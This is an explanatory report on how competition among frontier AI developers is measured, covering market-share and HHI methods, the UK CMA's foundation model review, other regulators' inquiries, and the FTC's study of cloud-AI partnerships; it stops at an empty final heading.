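# Measuring competition in frontier AI when dominant firms disclose little

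## What measuring competition in AI requires and what firms publish

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that people adapt to many uses, from answering questions to writing software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability of the time and are usually called frontier developers. How hard they compete affects prices and customer choice. It also affects safety policy, since a rule for frontier developers, or an agreement among them, works differently with three firms than with thirty.

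Measuring competition in frontier AI requires figures on sales, computing power and contracts, but the companies publish few of them. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, but notes that data on market shares are hard to get.

### From chips to applications

The supply chain behind an AI product starts with chips. Training a model requires a huge number of simple calculations at once, and graphics processing units (GPUs) suit that work. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* put Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI above 80%. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (the general name for these chips) used its technology. TSMC needs lithography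 machines to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML has brought to market the kind that the newest chips require.

Cloud providers come next. They install chips in data centers and rent out the processing power, known as compute. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD. Developers use compute to train models and then to run them for customers. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Applications come last, and include chatbots, coding assistants and features inside office software.

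Several companies work at more than one of these layers. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out compute, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its office software. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips, clouds, models and applications. Meta designs chips, trains models and puts those models into its messaging apps. Companies also invest across layers. ASML, which sells machines to chip factories, bought a stake in the French model developer Mistral.

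The *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, sorts these arrangements into types. Some firms do everything in-house. Some developers partner with cloud providers. In other cases, one firm supplies compute, another trains the model and an unrelated company sells the product built on it. A single company can appear in more than one of these chains, which makes them hard to diagram. Amazon, for example, sells its own models on its cloud platform alongside Anthropic's.

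### The steps of a competition assessment

A competition assessment usually begins with a merger or a complaint. The competition authority decides which products and sellers count as rivals, a step called market definition. It then calculates each seller's share and asks whether new firms could enter, whether customers could switch, and whether anyone controls an input that the others need.

US agencies often define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Justice Department's *Market Definition* sets out. They imagine that one firm owns every product in a group, such as AI models for writing software, and consider whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, often 5%. If the rise would lose money because too many customers would switch to general-purpose chatbots or go back to writing code by hand, the group is too narrow and the agency adds more substitutes.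 If the rise would be profitable, the group is a market. The rise can be profitable even when most of the lost sales go outside the group, provided the monopolist made little on those sales or makes a lot on the ones it recaptures within the group. The agencies may also test a drop in quality instead of a price rise, which helps with chatbots that are free to users.

The test can identify more than one valid market, including a narrow market inside a broad one. "AI models" might pass, and so might "AI models sold to US hospitals", if sellers can charge hospitals differently. A firm with a tenth of the broad market could hold half of the narrow one.

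Market shares also have to be measured in some unit. Revenue is the common choice, but the Justice Department's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* also lists units sold, production capacity, number of users and revenue from recently won customers. In AI, these measures can give different shares. A company that gives away a chatbot may have many users but little revenue. A cheap model that takes work from an expensive one may earn little and still be the rival that the expensive model's seller worries about most.

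Once the shares exist, the agencies usually condense them into the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so missing data on very small firms has little effect on the result.

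Suppose six developers hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% of a market. The squares of their shares are 900, 625, 400, 100, 100 and 25, which sum to an HHI of 2,150. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives about 4.7, so the market is as concentrated as one with between four and five equal firms. If the two 10% firms merged, the HHI would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 2,350.

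*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 defines a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, as the invented merger does. They also presume that a merger is illegal if it creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. Under the 2010 guidelines, a market was highly concentrated only above 2,500, so the invented merger would have fallen in the middle band, where mergers often warranted scrutiny but were not presumed illegal. The 2023 guidelines restored the 1,800 threshold, which the agencies had used from 1982 until 2010.

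The presumption can be rebutted, so evidence on entry, switching and inputs also matters. The agencies count a firm as already in the market if it would very likely enter quickly without large unrecoverable costs. Few outsiders could meet that test for frontier models, because a developer must pay for compute, data and scarce researchers before it sells anything. A supplier has far more power over a business that has built its records and security checks around that supplier than over one that can switch models in an afternoon. The OECD has singled out exclusive agreements that keep rivals from getting compute or reaching customers. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure, and it can happen even when market shares look healthy.

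### Why shares can mislead

Market shares describe the past, usually the past year. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC wrote that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares swing substantially over short periods as sellers change their offers. The market for AI models may fit this description. The OECD tracked which models offered the best quality at a given price and found that a model typically stayed in that group for only a few months. The number of developers with a model in the group rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

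This is good evidence that developers are under pressure, but it is evidence about models, and customers change suppliers more slowly than model rankings change. A company on a long contract does not switch each time a better model appears. The price index tracks unit prices, and a customer's bill can rise even as these fall, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more text per task. The OECD itself expects the risks to competition to grow, mainly because of the concentration in chips and cloud services.

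The choice of what to count can greatly change measured concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated HHIs for every layer of the AI supply chain and got three very different numbers for models. Counting the frontier models each developer released in 2025 gives about 490, which indicates an almost fragmented market. Counting usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many companies' models, gives about 1,150. Counting frontier models by their developers' country gives more than 5,000 for 2026, because nearly all come from the United States or China, though this figure is based on a provisional sample of 23 models.

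Akimitsu concluded that the model layer is competitive among firms and that the serious concentration is upstream, in steps such as advanced chip packaging, which scores 8,100. The upstream finding is hard to dispute, but the figures for models are much weaker. The release count covers 164 "frontier" models in one year and gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, whose users have chosen a service built for switching between models, so they are probably the customers least tied to any one supplier. Akimitsu calls this figure a proxy for a quantity that nobody outside the firms can observe, and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform.

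Better disclosure would not settle every question about how concentrated a market is. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) uses the fully public record of who holds a cryptocurrency token. Four defensible choices, such as which holders to include and whether to merge accounts with a common owner, moved the HHI of a single token from 109 to 2,336, or from no concern to highly concentrated under the 2023 thresholds.

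### Owning, renting and controlling compute

Compute seems easier to measure than sales because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. But a company's compute can be defined in different ways, and companies' rankings depend on the definition.

Owning chips is the simplest case, because the company has bought them and they appear on its balance sheet. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates how many chips each large company owns, but cautions that most frontier developers rent the chips they use. The CMA likewise found in 2024 that developers get compute mostly through the cloud, often as part of a partnership. A ranking by ownership therefore puts cloud providers at the top and may leave out a developer whose models lead the field.

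Control is the power to decide how chips are used, including which model they train, who gets priority when capacity runs short, and whether anyone may resell the time. The contract determines who has that power. If a cloud provider owns 100,000 chips and leases 60,000 of them to a developer for five years, a count by owner gives the provider 100,000 chips and the developer none, while a count by user gives the provider 40,000 and the developer 60,000. Neither count shows whether the provider can take chips back for its own models or whether the developer has promised to use no other cloud. Those clauses matter most when chips are scarce, and the OECD says demand for AI compute often exceeds supply.

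### What is public and what is not

Publicly traded companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, must publish accounts that show audited revenue, capital spending and some large commitments. The reported categories rarely match what is needed to measure competition in AI. A cloud division's revenue mixes AI with ordinary storage and web hosting, and Nvidia reports its data-center sales but typically identifies its largest customers only by letter. Private companies have no comparable duty until they prepare to list their shares.

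Developers publish list prices for access to their models, and the OECD built its price index from such data. Large customers may negotiate undisclosed discounts. Much of the other public information, including user numbers, funding rounds and revenue, comes from press statements, and companies choose when to release these figures and how to define them. Two sellers can record the same kind of sale differently, with one counting everything customers pay through a reseller (gross revenue) and the other only the part it keeps (net revenue).

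Several things that an assessment would need are normally secret:

- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, which leading developers now seldom state;
- the terms of compute and investment contracts, including price, exclusivity, minimum spending and the right to leave;
- internal models, which a developer uses itself but has not released.

Internal models have no sales, so they add nothing to a firm's market share, even if they speed up its research. They are also missing from simpler counts. When the CMA reported more than 330 known foundation models in 2024, it noted that the count included only models in the public domain and that there might be private ones.

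Companies can decline researchers' requests for the missing information, but some public bodies can legally require documents or data through a compulsory information order. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the US commission order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In a merger review, US agencies can require extensive internal documents before a deal closes. The European Commission can demand information by formal decision and fine companies that refuse or mislead it. The CMA has similar powers once it opens a formal merger, market or antitrust case. Judges can also order parties to a lawsuit to produce records.

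Even when an authority compels a company to disclose information, confidentiality law limits what the authority may publish, so readers often get ranges, averages or descriptions with the company names removed. Authorities also have little power over companies that do no business in their territory, which leaves a gap because many of the leading models come from China.

With this partial data, regulators and researchers try to estimate market structure, compute holdings and dependence. Market structure is who sells competing products and how large each seller is. Compute holdings are the chips each company owns or can use. Dependence is how far a firm relies on another for compute, money or customers, and how hard it would be to leave. For example, a developer could sell 40% of all model access, own no chips and run everything on one provider's cloud. It would look dominant if measured by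 market share but would not appear at all in a count of chip owners. Regulators and researchers would need to see its contracts to know how much of its position the cloud provider could take away.

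## The UK review of foundation models and similar inquiries

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened a review of foundation models in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because the review was not a merger, market or antitrust case, the CMA could not order companies to hand over their contracts. Instead, it spoke with willing companies and read what they had published.

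### What the CMA had to work with

The CMA's initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published that September, drew on public material such as AI research papers and on discussions with more than 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that build on models, consumer groups and academics. It described a range of possible outcomes, from good to worrying, and listed the uncertainties that would determine which occurred, such as whether developers would come to need data that only a few companies own. The report was fairly optimistic. The law firm Slaughter and May (2023) reported that the CMA saw evidence of "currently vibrant competition" among developers and counted around 160 models released since 2018.

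Seven months later, in April 2024, the CMA published a short update paper, followed within days by a longer technical report. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the authority had begun the work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns".

The CMA's new evidence was of the same kind as the evidence for its first report. It took feedback on that report from more than 30 stakeholders, held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society groups, and then spoke with about 20 stakeholders. Its numbers came mostly from public sources. It took its total of more than 330 models from Ecosystem Graphs, a database kept by researchers at Stanford University, which listed more than 120 releases between September 2023 and March 2024. Adding 120 models to the earlier count of 160 gives only 280, so about 50 models must have entered the total some other way, perhaps because the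 researchers added older models that they had missed. Part of the apparent growth in the market may therefore come from the database becoming more complete.

Much of the evidence on model quality came from the developers. The CMA reported Google's claim that its Gemini Ultra model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks, Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 did the same, and the startup Adept's claim that its own model ranked third among those that handle both text and images.

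The best statistical evidence came from the Office for National Statistics, which surveyed British businesses about November 2023 and found that 15% used at least one of the AI technologies it asked about. Among businesses with 250 or more staff, 46% did. These figures help show how far AI had spread, but not whose models the businesses were paying for.

### Mapping the partnerships

The CMA's map of deals drew the most attention of its 2024 work. The CMA searched public sources for links since 2019 between six companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and firms that develop models, build products on them, or supply data or software tools for them. It found more than 90 links, which it called an "interconnected web". In several cases, more than one of the six had invested in or partnered with the same firm.

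The CMA's rules for what counted as a link were broad:

- A partnership was any relationship that either company had publicly described as a "partnership" or "collaboration".
- An investment was a payment of cash. Credits to spend on a cloud provider's computers did not count, though a deal paid in credits could still appear on the map as a partnership.
- A single relationship could be both, and the map could include deals that the companies had announced but not completed.

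These rules group very different arrangements together. Some links supplied a developer with compute. Others let one company use another's data, as in Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit, or placed a startup's models in a cloud provider's online catalog. Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and $16 million in the French developer Mistral in 2024. A map shows each relationship as one line, although the first investment was 625 times the size of the second.

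A firm with a higher count can even be less dependent. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all distributed Mistral's models, so Mistral could have lost one of them and still reached customers through the others. OpenAI's models were available on only one outside company's cloud platform, Microsoft's Azure, which gave Microsoft far more leverage over OpenAI than any of the three had over Mistral. Counting cloud distributors would still make Mistral look three times as entangled as OpenAI.

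The method has other weaknesses. Companies announce the deals they want people to know about, so an unannounced supply contract would be missing. The CMA knew that Apple had invested in AI companies but left those investments out because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models, so Apple's part in the market may be larger than the map shows. The CMA also collected only deals that involved the six companies. Without a count of all partnerships in the industry, the 90 deals could be most of them or a small fraction.

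A link between two firms also does not show whether their deal helped or hurt competition. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give a small developer scarce chips and bring its models to market faster, and that they may be essential to independent developers' success. It proposed to be most concerned about deals with some of these features: one partner controls an input that developers need, the models are highly capable, one partner is powerful in a market where the models will be used, or one partner gains influence over the other's decisions. Outsiders can form a view on the first three, but influence depends on contract terms and on what the partners tell each other, which the CMA could not learn from press releases. The US Federal Trade Commission later used legal orders to obtain such terms for three partnerships.

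### Three risks and the evidence for them

In its 2024 reports, the CMA warned of three risks, including that companies controlling compute, data or expertise would restrict access to protect themselves from competition. The CMA had good evidence that these inputs were scarce. Only a handful of companies could rely on their own compute, and press reports described waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chip and pay packages of $10 million for researchers.

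A firm that controls a scarce input can harm rivals that need it, and it has a motive to do so if it owns a competing model. But the CMA based its argument for this risk only on that ability and motive, and cited no cloud provider that had turned a developer away. Some stakeholders blamed the chip shortage on limited manufacturing capacity, which would have caused delays even if every supplier had treated developers fairly.

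Another risk was that powerful companies would use products people already have, such as search engines and office software, to steer them toward particular models. The evidence was public, since Microsoft had built its own and OpenAI's models into Office, Windows and Bing, and Google was using its own model in search. The CMA also described a possible feedback loop, in which exclusive access to a strong model improves a product, the product attracts more users, and their data improves the next model. But it lacked evidence on customers' behavior, such as how many office workers had tried a rival assistant and whether anything had made switching difficult.

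The last risk was that partnerships would extend the power that large companies already had. The main evidence was the map, which has the limits described above. The CMA added that most of the deals did not appear to give the larger company a stake of 50% or more, that some would fall outside merger rules, and that companies may have structured some deals to avoid those rules. These points support its decision to examine individual deals more closely, but they do not show that the partnerships had reduced competition. The CMA was careful to write about what the companies could do.

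### What the CMA has done since

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity and then write rules for that company, called conduct requirements. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK digital markets regime in action* that only companies with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide qualify. The CMA must also find that the company's market power is substantial and entrenched. In a designation investigation, the CMA can demand information, which it could not do in the foundation model review.

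The 2024 technical report listed mobile devices, search and productivity software as possible candidates, and the CMA has since pursued all three. In October 2025 it designated Google in search and search advertising, and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. On October 16, 2026 it proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the CMA cited barriers to switching and was also looking at bundling and at whether rivals of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can compete. A final decision is due by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). All of these cases concern routes to customers, where the CMA's 2024 evidence was strongest, and none concerns the supply of compute.

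Google carries out more than 90% of UK searches, and the CMA had to decide which of its AI products counted as part of search. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers in Google's search service, but left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant. Press Gazette's *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* reports that the CMA excluded Gemini because it found that the share of people using it much as they use a search engine was "very low". Newspaper publishers objected. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, argued that Google planned to use its dominance of search to dominate AI. The CMA promised to keep the exclusion under review.

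The difficulty came back when the CMA proposed that Android phones and the Chrome browser should offer users a choice of search engines. It later revised the plan so that AI assistants could also appear on the list. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants* reports the CMA's explanation that people were increasingly using services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of search engines. So the CMA treats assistants as rivals to Google Search when it gives users a choice, yet it does not count Google's own assistant as part of search. Both positions can be right, since a small group of switchers can matter to competition even if most people use an assistant for other things. But they depend heavily on a usage figure that can change within a year.

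The companies' responses, which the CMA published on October 26, 2026, followed their interests. According to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), Google opposed the change, OpenAI wanted broader eligibility, and the search company DuckDuckGo warned that the method of allocating places could favor large AI apps. The CMA was still weighing the responses in early November (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026).

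The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, is already in force. Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain clearly how it uses that content.

Parts of the CMA's 2024 description are now out of date. GPT-4, then widely regarded as a leading model, is several generations behind. The CMA found that most chatbots for individuals were free or cost up to $20 a month, but OpenAI introduced a $200 monthly plan that December. Adept, which the CMA had listed among the developers with competitive models, lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon within three months. AI agents, which the CMA mentioned only as a possibility that stakeholders had raised, are now a large business. The CMA's concern about chips and cloud services is less dated, and the OECD reached a similar view in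 2026.

### How other authorities gathered evidence

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on generative AI on June 28, 2024. Like the CMA, it relied on consultation. According to a note that France submitted to the OECD in December 2025, more than 40 companies and about ten associations responded to a public call for comments. The authority also held many interviews with suppliers, customers, ministries and other regulators, including the CMA, the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Portuguese competition authority. Talking to other regulators probably improved the French work, but agreement among the authorities is weaker evidence than it looks, because they interviewed overlapping sets of companies and had read or discussed one another's findings.

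Three Asian authorities used variations on the same method. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper in October 2024, invited public comments, interviewed companies, and issued a fuller report in June 2025. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission based its December 2024 report partly on a written survey of Korean and foreign AI companies. Survey answers are easier to compare than public comments because every firm answers the same questions. The Competition Commission of India had an outside body, the Management Development Institute Society, survey and interview startups and other participants for a study published in October 2025.

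All of these authorities can demand documents when they investigate a suspected breach of competition law, but for these studies Japan, India and France relied mainly on what companies agreed to provide. That is a reasonable way to learn about a new industry, and startups may speak more freely in an interview than in a legal proceeding. But the companies with the most useful information, such as the terms on which a cloud provider supplies a rival developer, also have the most reason to withhold it. A small firm may be just as reluctant to criticize the cloud provider it depends on.

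In January 2026 the French authority opened an inquiry into AI agents, which led to *Opinion 26-A-05* of July 17, 2026. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the authority built its own AI agents and ran 550 shopping queries through them. This kind of test needs no cooperation from the companies, and other researchers can in principle repeat it. It can show how an agent behaves, such as which shops it recommends, but not why, and the results may not hold after the next model update.

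In the same opinion, the authority concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. That combined share is enough to calculate a minimum for the HHI, the concentration index, without knowing how the three firms divide it. The sum of squared shares is smallest when the three are equal, at 28% each, which gives 3 × 28² = 2,352. An unequal split or sales by other firms would raise the HHI. The market is therefore highly concentrated by the US threshold of 1,800.

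Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter is well below that threshold. The two results cover different products and customers, so they do not contradict each other. Agents are also harder to define than models, since many chatbots now carry out tasks and many agents run on models from several companies. A wider or narrower definition would change the 84% figure.

### The G7 and the dispute over the Digital Markets Act

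Competition authorities from the G7 countries meet every year to discuss digital markets. The French authority and the French economy ministry's competition directorate hosted the latest meeting in Paris on December 4, 2026. Its subject was the key inputs into AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

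At the 2024 G7 meeting, which Italy chaired, participants had already discussed concentrated control of crucial inputs, barriers to entry, and partnerships between large technology companies and innovative smaller ones. They also adopted a communiqué committing them to protect competition in AI. The meetings help authorities share methods and experience, but the G7 cannot order a company to disclose anything, so each authority still has to collect its own evidence under its own law.

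The European Union can regulate more directly through its Digital Markets Act, which imposes obligations on "gatekeepers", large platforms that connect businesses with customers. The EU presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Regulators can apply this presumption without defining a market or calculating shares, the hardest parts of a competition assessment. The law covers only listed types of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Generative AI is not a category of its own, though some policymakers and publishers want to add it.

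Trade groups for large technology companies, such as CCIA Europe, oppose this. They argue that the Digital Markets Act was designed for settled markets with entrenched platforms, while AI developers overtake one another every few months and new ones keep appearing. They say regulating now could freeze the market and delay new products in Europe. They add that existing antitrust law can deal with abuses as they occur, and that the Act already applies to AI features inside a designated service such as a search engine.

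The OECD found rapid turnover among the best-value models, which supports this argument. If quality were all that mattered, a rule written for today's leaders might soon apply to the wrong companies.

The argument is weaker for distribution. An office worker whose employer pays for Microsoft's software sees Copilot there every day, whichever model is best, and Google can put its AI answers above the search results that most people in Britain use. These advantages have lasted through several generations of models. Waiting for abuses is also risky, since antitrust cases often take years, and by then customers may have settled on an assistant. The existing law can address some of these advantages through the services it already covers, so there is good reason to test it there before creating a new category. It is less useful for a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT, unless the Commission can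 classify the assistant as one of the listed types.

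## The US study of three cloud and AI partnerships

The CMA counted more than 90 links between large technology companies and AI firms, but it had no power to demand the contracts behind them. The US Federal Trade Commission examined only three partnerships and made the companies hand over their agreements and internal documents. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, and to Anthropic and its partners Amazon and Google, whose order went to its parent company, Alphabet. The commission chose these deals because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

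### The orders

The commission issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions about their business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. A 2021 FTC study under the same power found 616 deals by five large technology companies that had fallen outside the US system for reporting mergers in advance.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each company 45 days to respond, though the companies were still supplying information in September. The orders asked for:

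- every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and the reasons for the deal;
- evidence of influence over the partner's product launches, prices, hiring and choice of customers, as well as any board seats and regular meetings;
- studies for senior managers of how the deal might affect competition;
- documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, and the company's willingness to supply cloud computing or AI to others;
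- anything the company had already given to other governments on these subjects.

The FTC's request about willingness to supply others addressed a gap in the CMA's evidence. The CMA could show that cloud providers had a motive to refuse to supply rivals, but not what they had decided. However, the FTC sent no orders to competing developers or smaller cloud companies, so the study lacks accounts from firms that the partnerships might have hurt.

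Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The total was $24.3 billion, which an FTC blog post described as "more than $20 billion". FTC staff took the three investment figures from company statements and press reports. The compelled documents instead showed what the companies had agreed to in exchange for the money.

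### What the cloud providers received

The partnerships gave the providers a financial interest in the developers' success. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights. Staff knew of no public statement about the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI, but press reports said the profit it could receive was capped at $92 billion. According to other press reports, all three deals also gave the provider a share of the developer's revenue, including revenue from the developer's own API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model). Such a clause lets a provider earn money even when a customer buys directly from the developer instead of through the provider's cloud.

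The providers also gained a say in the developers' affairs, though it is hard to tell how much. At least one deal let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one director, Reid Hoffman, sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff noted that the providers had used their rights to varying degrees. The readable text contains no general veto over a developer's business.

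Limits on where a developer could buy and sell had more practical effect. OpenAI had named Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider" in 2019 and reaffirmed this in 2023. In at least one partnership, the developer also could not release a new model to its own API customers before offering it on the provider's cloud, or keep a much better version for them. Such a clause stops a developer from using its best product to win customers away from the provider's platform, and it would not appear in any count of partnerships.

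All three deals committed the developer to spending heavily on the investor's cloud. Anthropic reportedly promised Amazon at least $4 billion over five years, after Amazon's initial investment of the same size. It promised Google at least $3 billion, more than Google had invested. The public figure for OpenAI was only "billions". Staff called this pattern circular spending and suggested that it may have reduced the investors' risk.

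Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If the service costs the provider 60 cents for each dollar of sales, the provider ends up $2.4 billion out of pocket, with $4 billion worth of shares and $4 billion in reported cloud revenue. One provider made a similar calculation in an internal document that the FTC quoted. If its partner ran out of money, the provider expected at least to recover what it had spent on equipment, and it could rent the capacity to others or use it itself.

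One of the companies had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract. Staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

The developers also benefited, gaining scarce compute, engineering support and access to the providers' business customers. Some of their discounts were much larger than advertised ones, such as Google's offer of about 56% off some AI chips over three years. Staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar prices, because the study did not collect that information.

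### Access to a competitor's information

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell their own models alongside their partner's, so the partnerships gave them an unusually close view of a competitor. At least one provider received customer counts and weekly revenue trends for its partner's API, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which would help it decide what data centers and chips to build.

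Technical knowledge also passed between the partners. Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the developer's core technology. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Some companies placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. A provider also described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests it expected to need the developer less over time.

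A provider can also learn about companies it has no partnership with. Microsoft's cloud catalog held nearly 1,700 models in May 2024, many of them from other developers. By running the catalog, Microsoft could learn which kinds of model customers want and how much they use each kind, while a rival without a platform would have to guess.

### What the redactions hide

The commission blacked out names, percentages and whole passages to protect the companies' confidential information. In one quotation, an employee of a cloud provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. The published version omits the size of the discounts and the products they applied to.

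Staff often wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming it. With three partnerships, that phrase fits seven combinations, and "multiple partnerships" fits four. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the parity clause, the advance notice of decisions and the weekly revenue data all came from the same deal. If they did, one developer was tightly bound to its provider. If each came from a different deal, all three relationships were looser, which has very different implications for competition.

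The redactions also removed the revenue-sharing terms and the subjects on which one provider could give its partner input. The public learned that such rights existed, which is more than press releases had revealed. It did not learn enough to compare the developers' positions.

### The commissioners' dispute

The commission voted 5–0 to release the report, but its members disagreed about the last part, where staff listed three "areas to watch": the partnerships might limit other developers' access to compute and talent, make it harder for the cloud providers' AI partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud providers information that their competitors lack.

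Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can tie developers to one provider, cut startups off from what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information in ways that harm competition. Her statement went further than the staff report, which mostly described what could happen and excluded analysis of the effect on competition from its scope.

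Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the list of concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. But he also wanted the commission to make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat.

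Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these objections but valued the detail about how the companies worked together. She suggested that a future study might look at whether such agreements restrict free speech. Ferguson became chairman days later, when the administration changed. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs took the two statements as a sign that the commission would keep scrutinizing large technology companies' role in AI.

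The evidence is stronger for some concerns than for others. On compute, one provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Together with the complaint about hoarding, this is good evidence of a shortage and suggests that discounts for big customers made it worse, but it does not show that a provider turned away a rival to protect its partner. Staff did not know whether the shortage had since eased, and the public cannot tell whether the partners were the ones hoarding chips. Ferguson's criticism is fair here.

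The criticism that the study is speculative is much less fair on sensitive information. The documents show that providers received their partners' financial data and planned to use their partners' model outputs. The harm is speculative, since staff did not identify a product that a provider had improved to its partner's detriment.

The contracts are solid evidence about switching cloud providers, but the technical evidence is thin. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2019. Staff inferred that the move was still going on in December 2020 from a change labeled "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, an older model. That inference is weak because a single late edit to old code might have been housekeeping. The point about chips is stronger. Amazon's AI chips are available only through Amazon's cloud, and the software for using them does not run on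 Nvidia's chips, so a developer that relies on them has to rewrite code as well as move data to switch.

### Defining dependence

The FTC's findings suggest four parts of dependence that an authority could check for any developer:

- The share of compute from one supplier is the amount a developer gets from its largest supplier in a year, divided by all the compute it uses. For OpenAI this was close to 100% while Azure was its exclusive cloud. Anthropic had commitments to both Amazon and Google, which gave it an alternative if one of them treated it badly.
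- Switching has a cost in money and in time. The money includes any spending commitment that the developer must still honor, the work of moving data and rewriting software, and the discounts it would lose. The time is how many months it would take to run the same workload elsewhere.
- Consent rights are decisions that the developer cannot make without the supplier's agreement, such as using another cloud, selling through a competitor or accepting an acquisition. A right to be consulted is weaker, because the developer can listen and then do as it likes.
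- The supplier may also be a rival. An authority would check whether it sells competing models and what it can see of the developer's technology, customers and finances.

If Anthropic spent its original, publicly reported $4 billion commitment with Amazon evenly over five years, it would have $2.4 billion left to spend after two. If it had to pay whether or not it used the service, leaving at that point would cost $2.4 billion, plus any cost of moving its files. Anthropic has since signed much larger compute contracts, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of its current position.

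Combining the four parts into one score would hide important differences in how developers depend on their suppliers. A developer could buy all its compute from one provider and still be fairly independent if it used standard chips and could leave within a month. Another could buy only half from its main supplier but need that supplier's permission to release a model. Only the first part is a simple percentage, and developers do not publish the data needed to calculate it. An authority could establish the other three from contracts and internal documents like those the FTC obtained.

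### How the Microsoft-OpenAI terms changed

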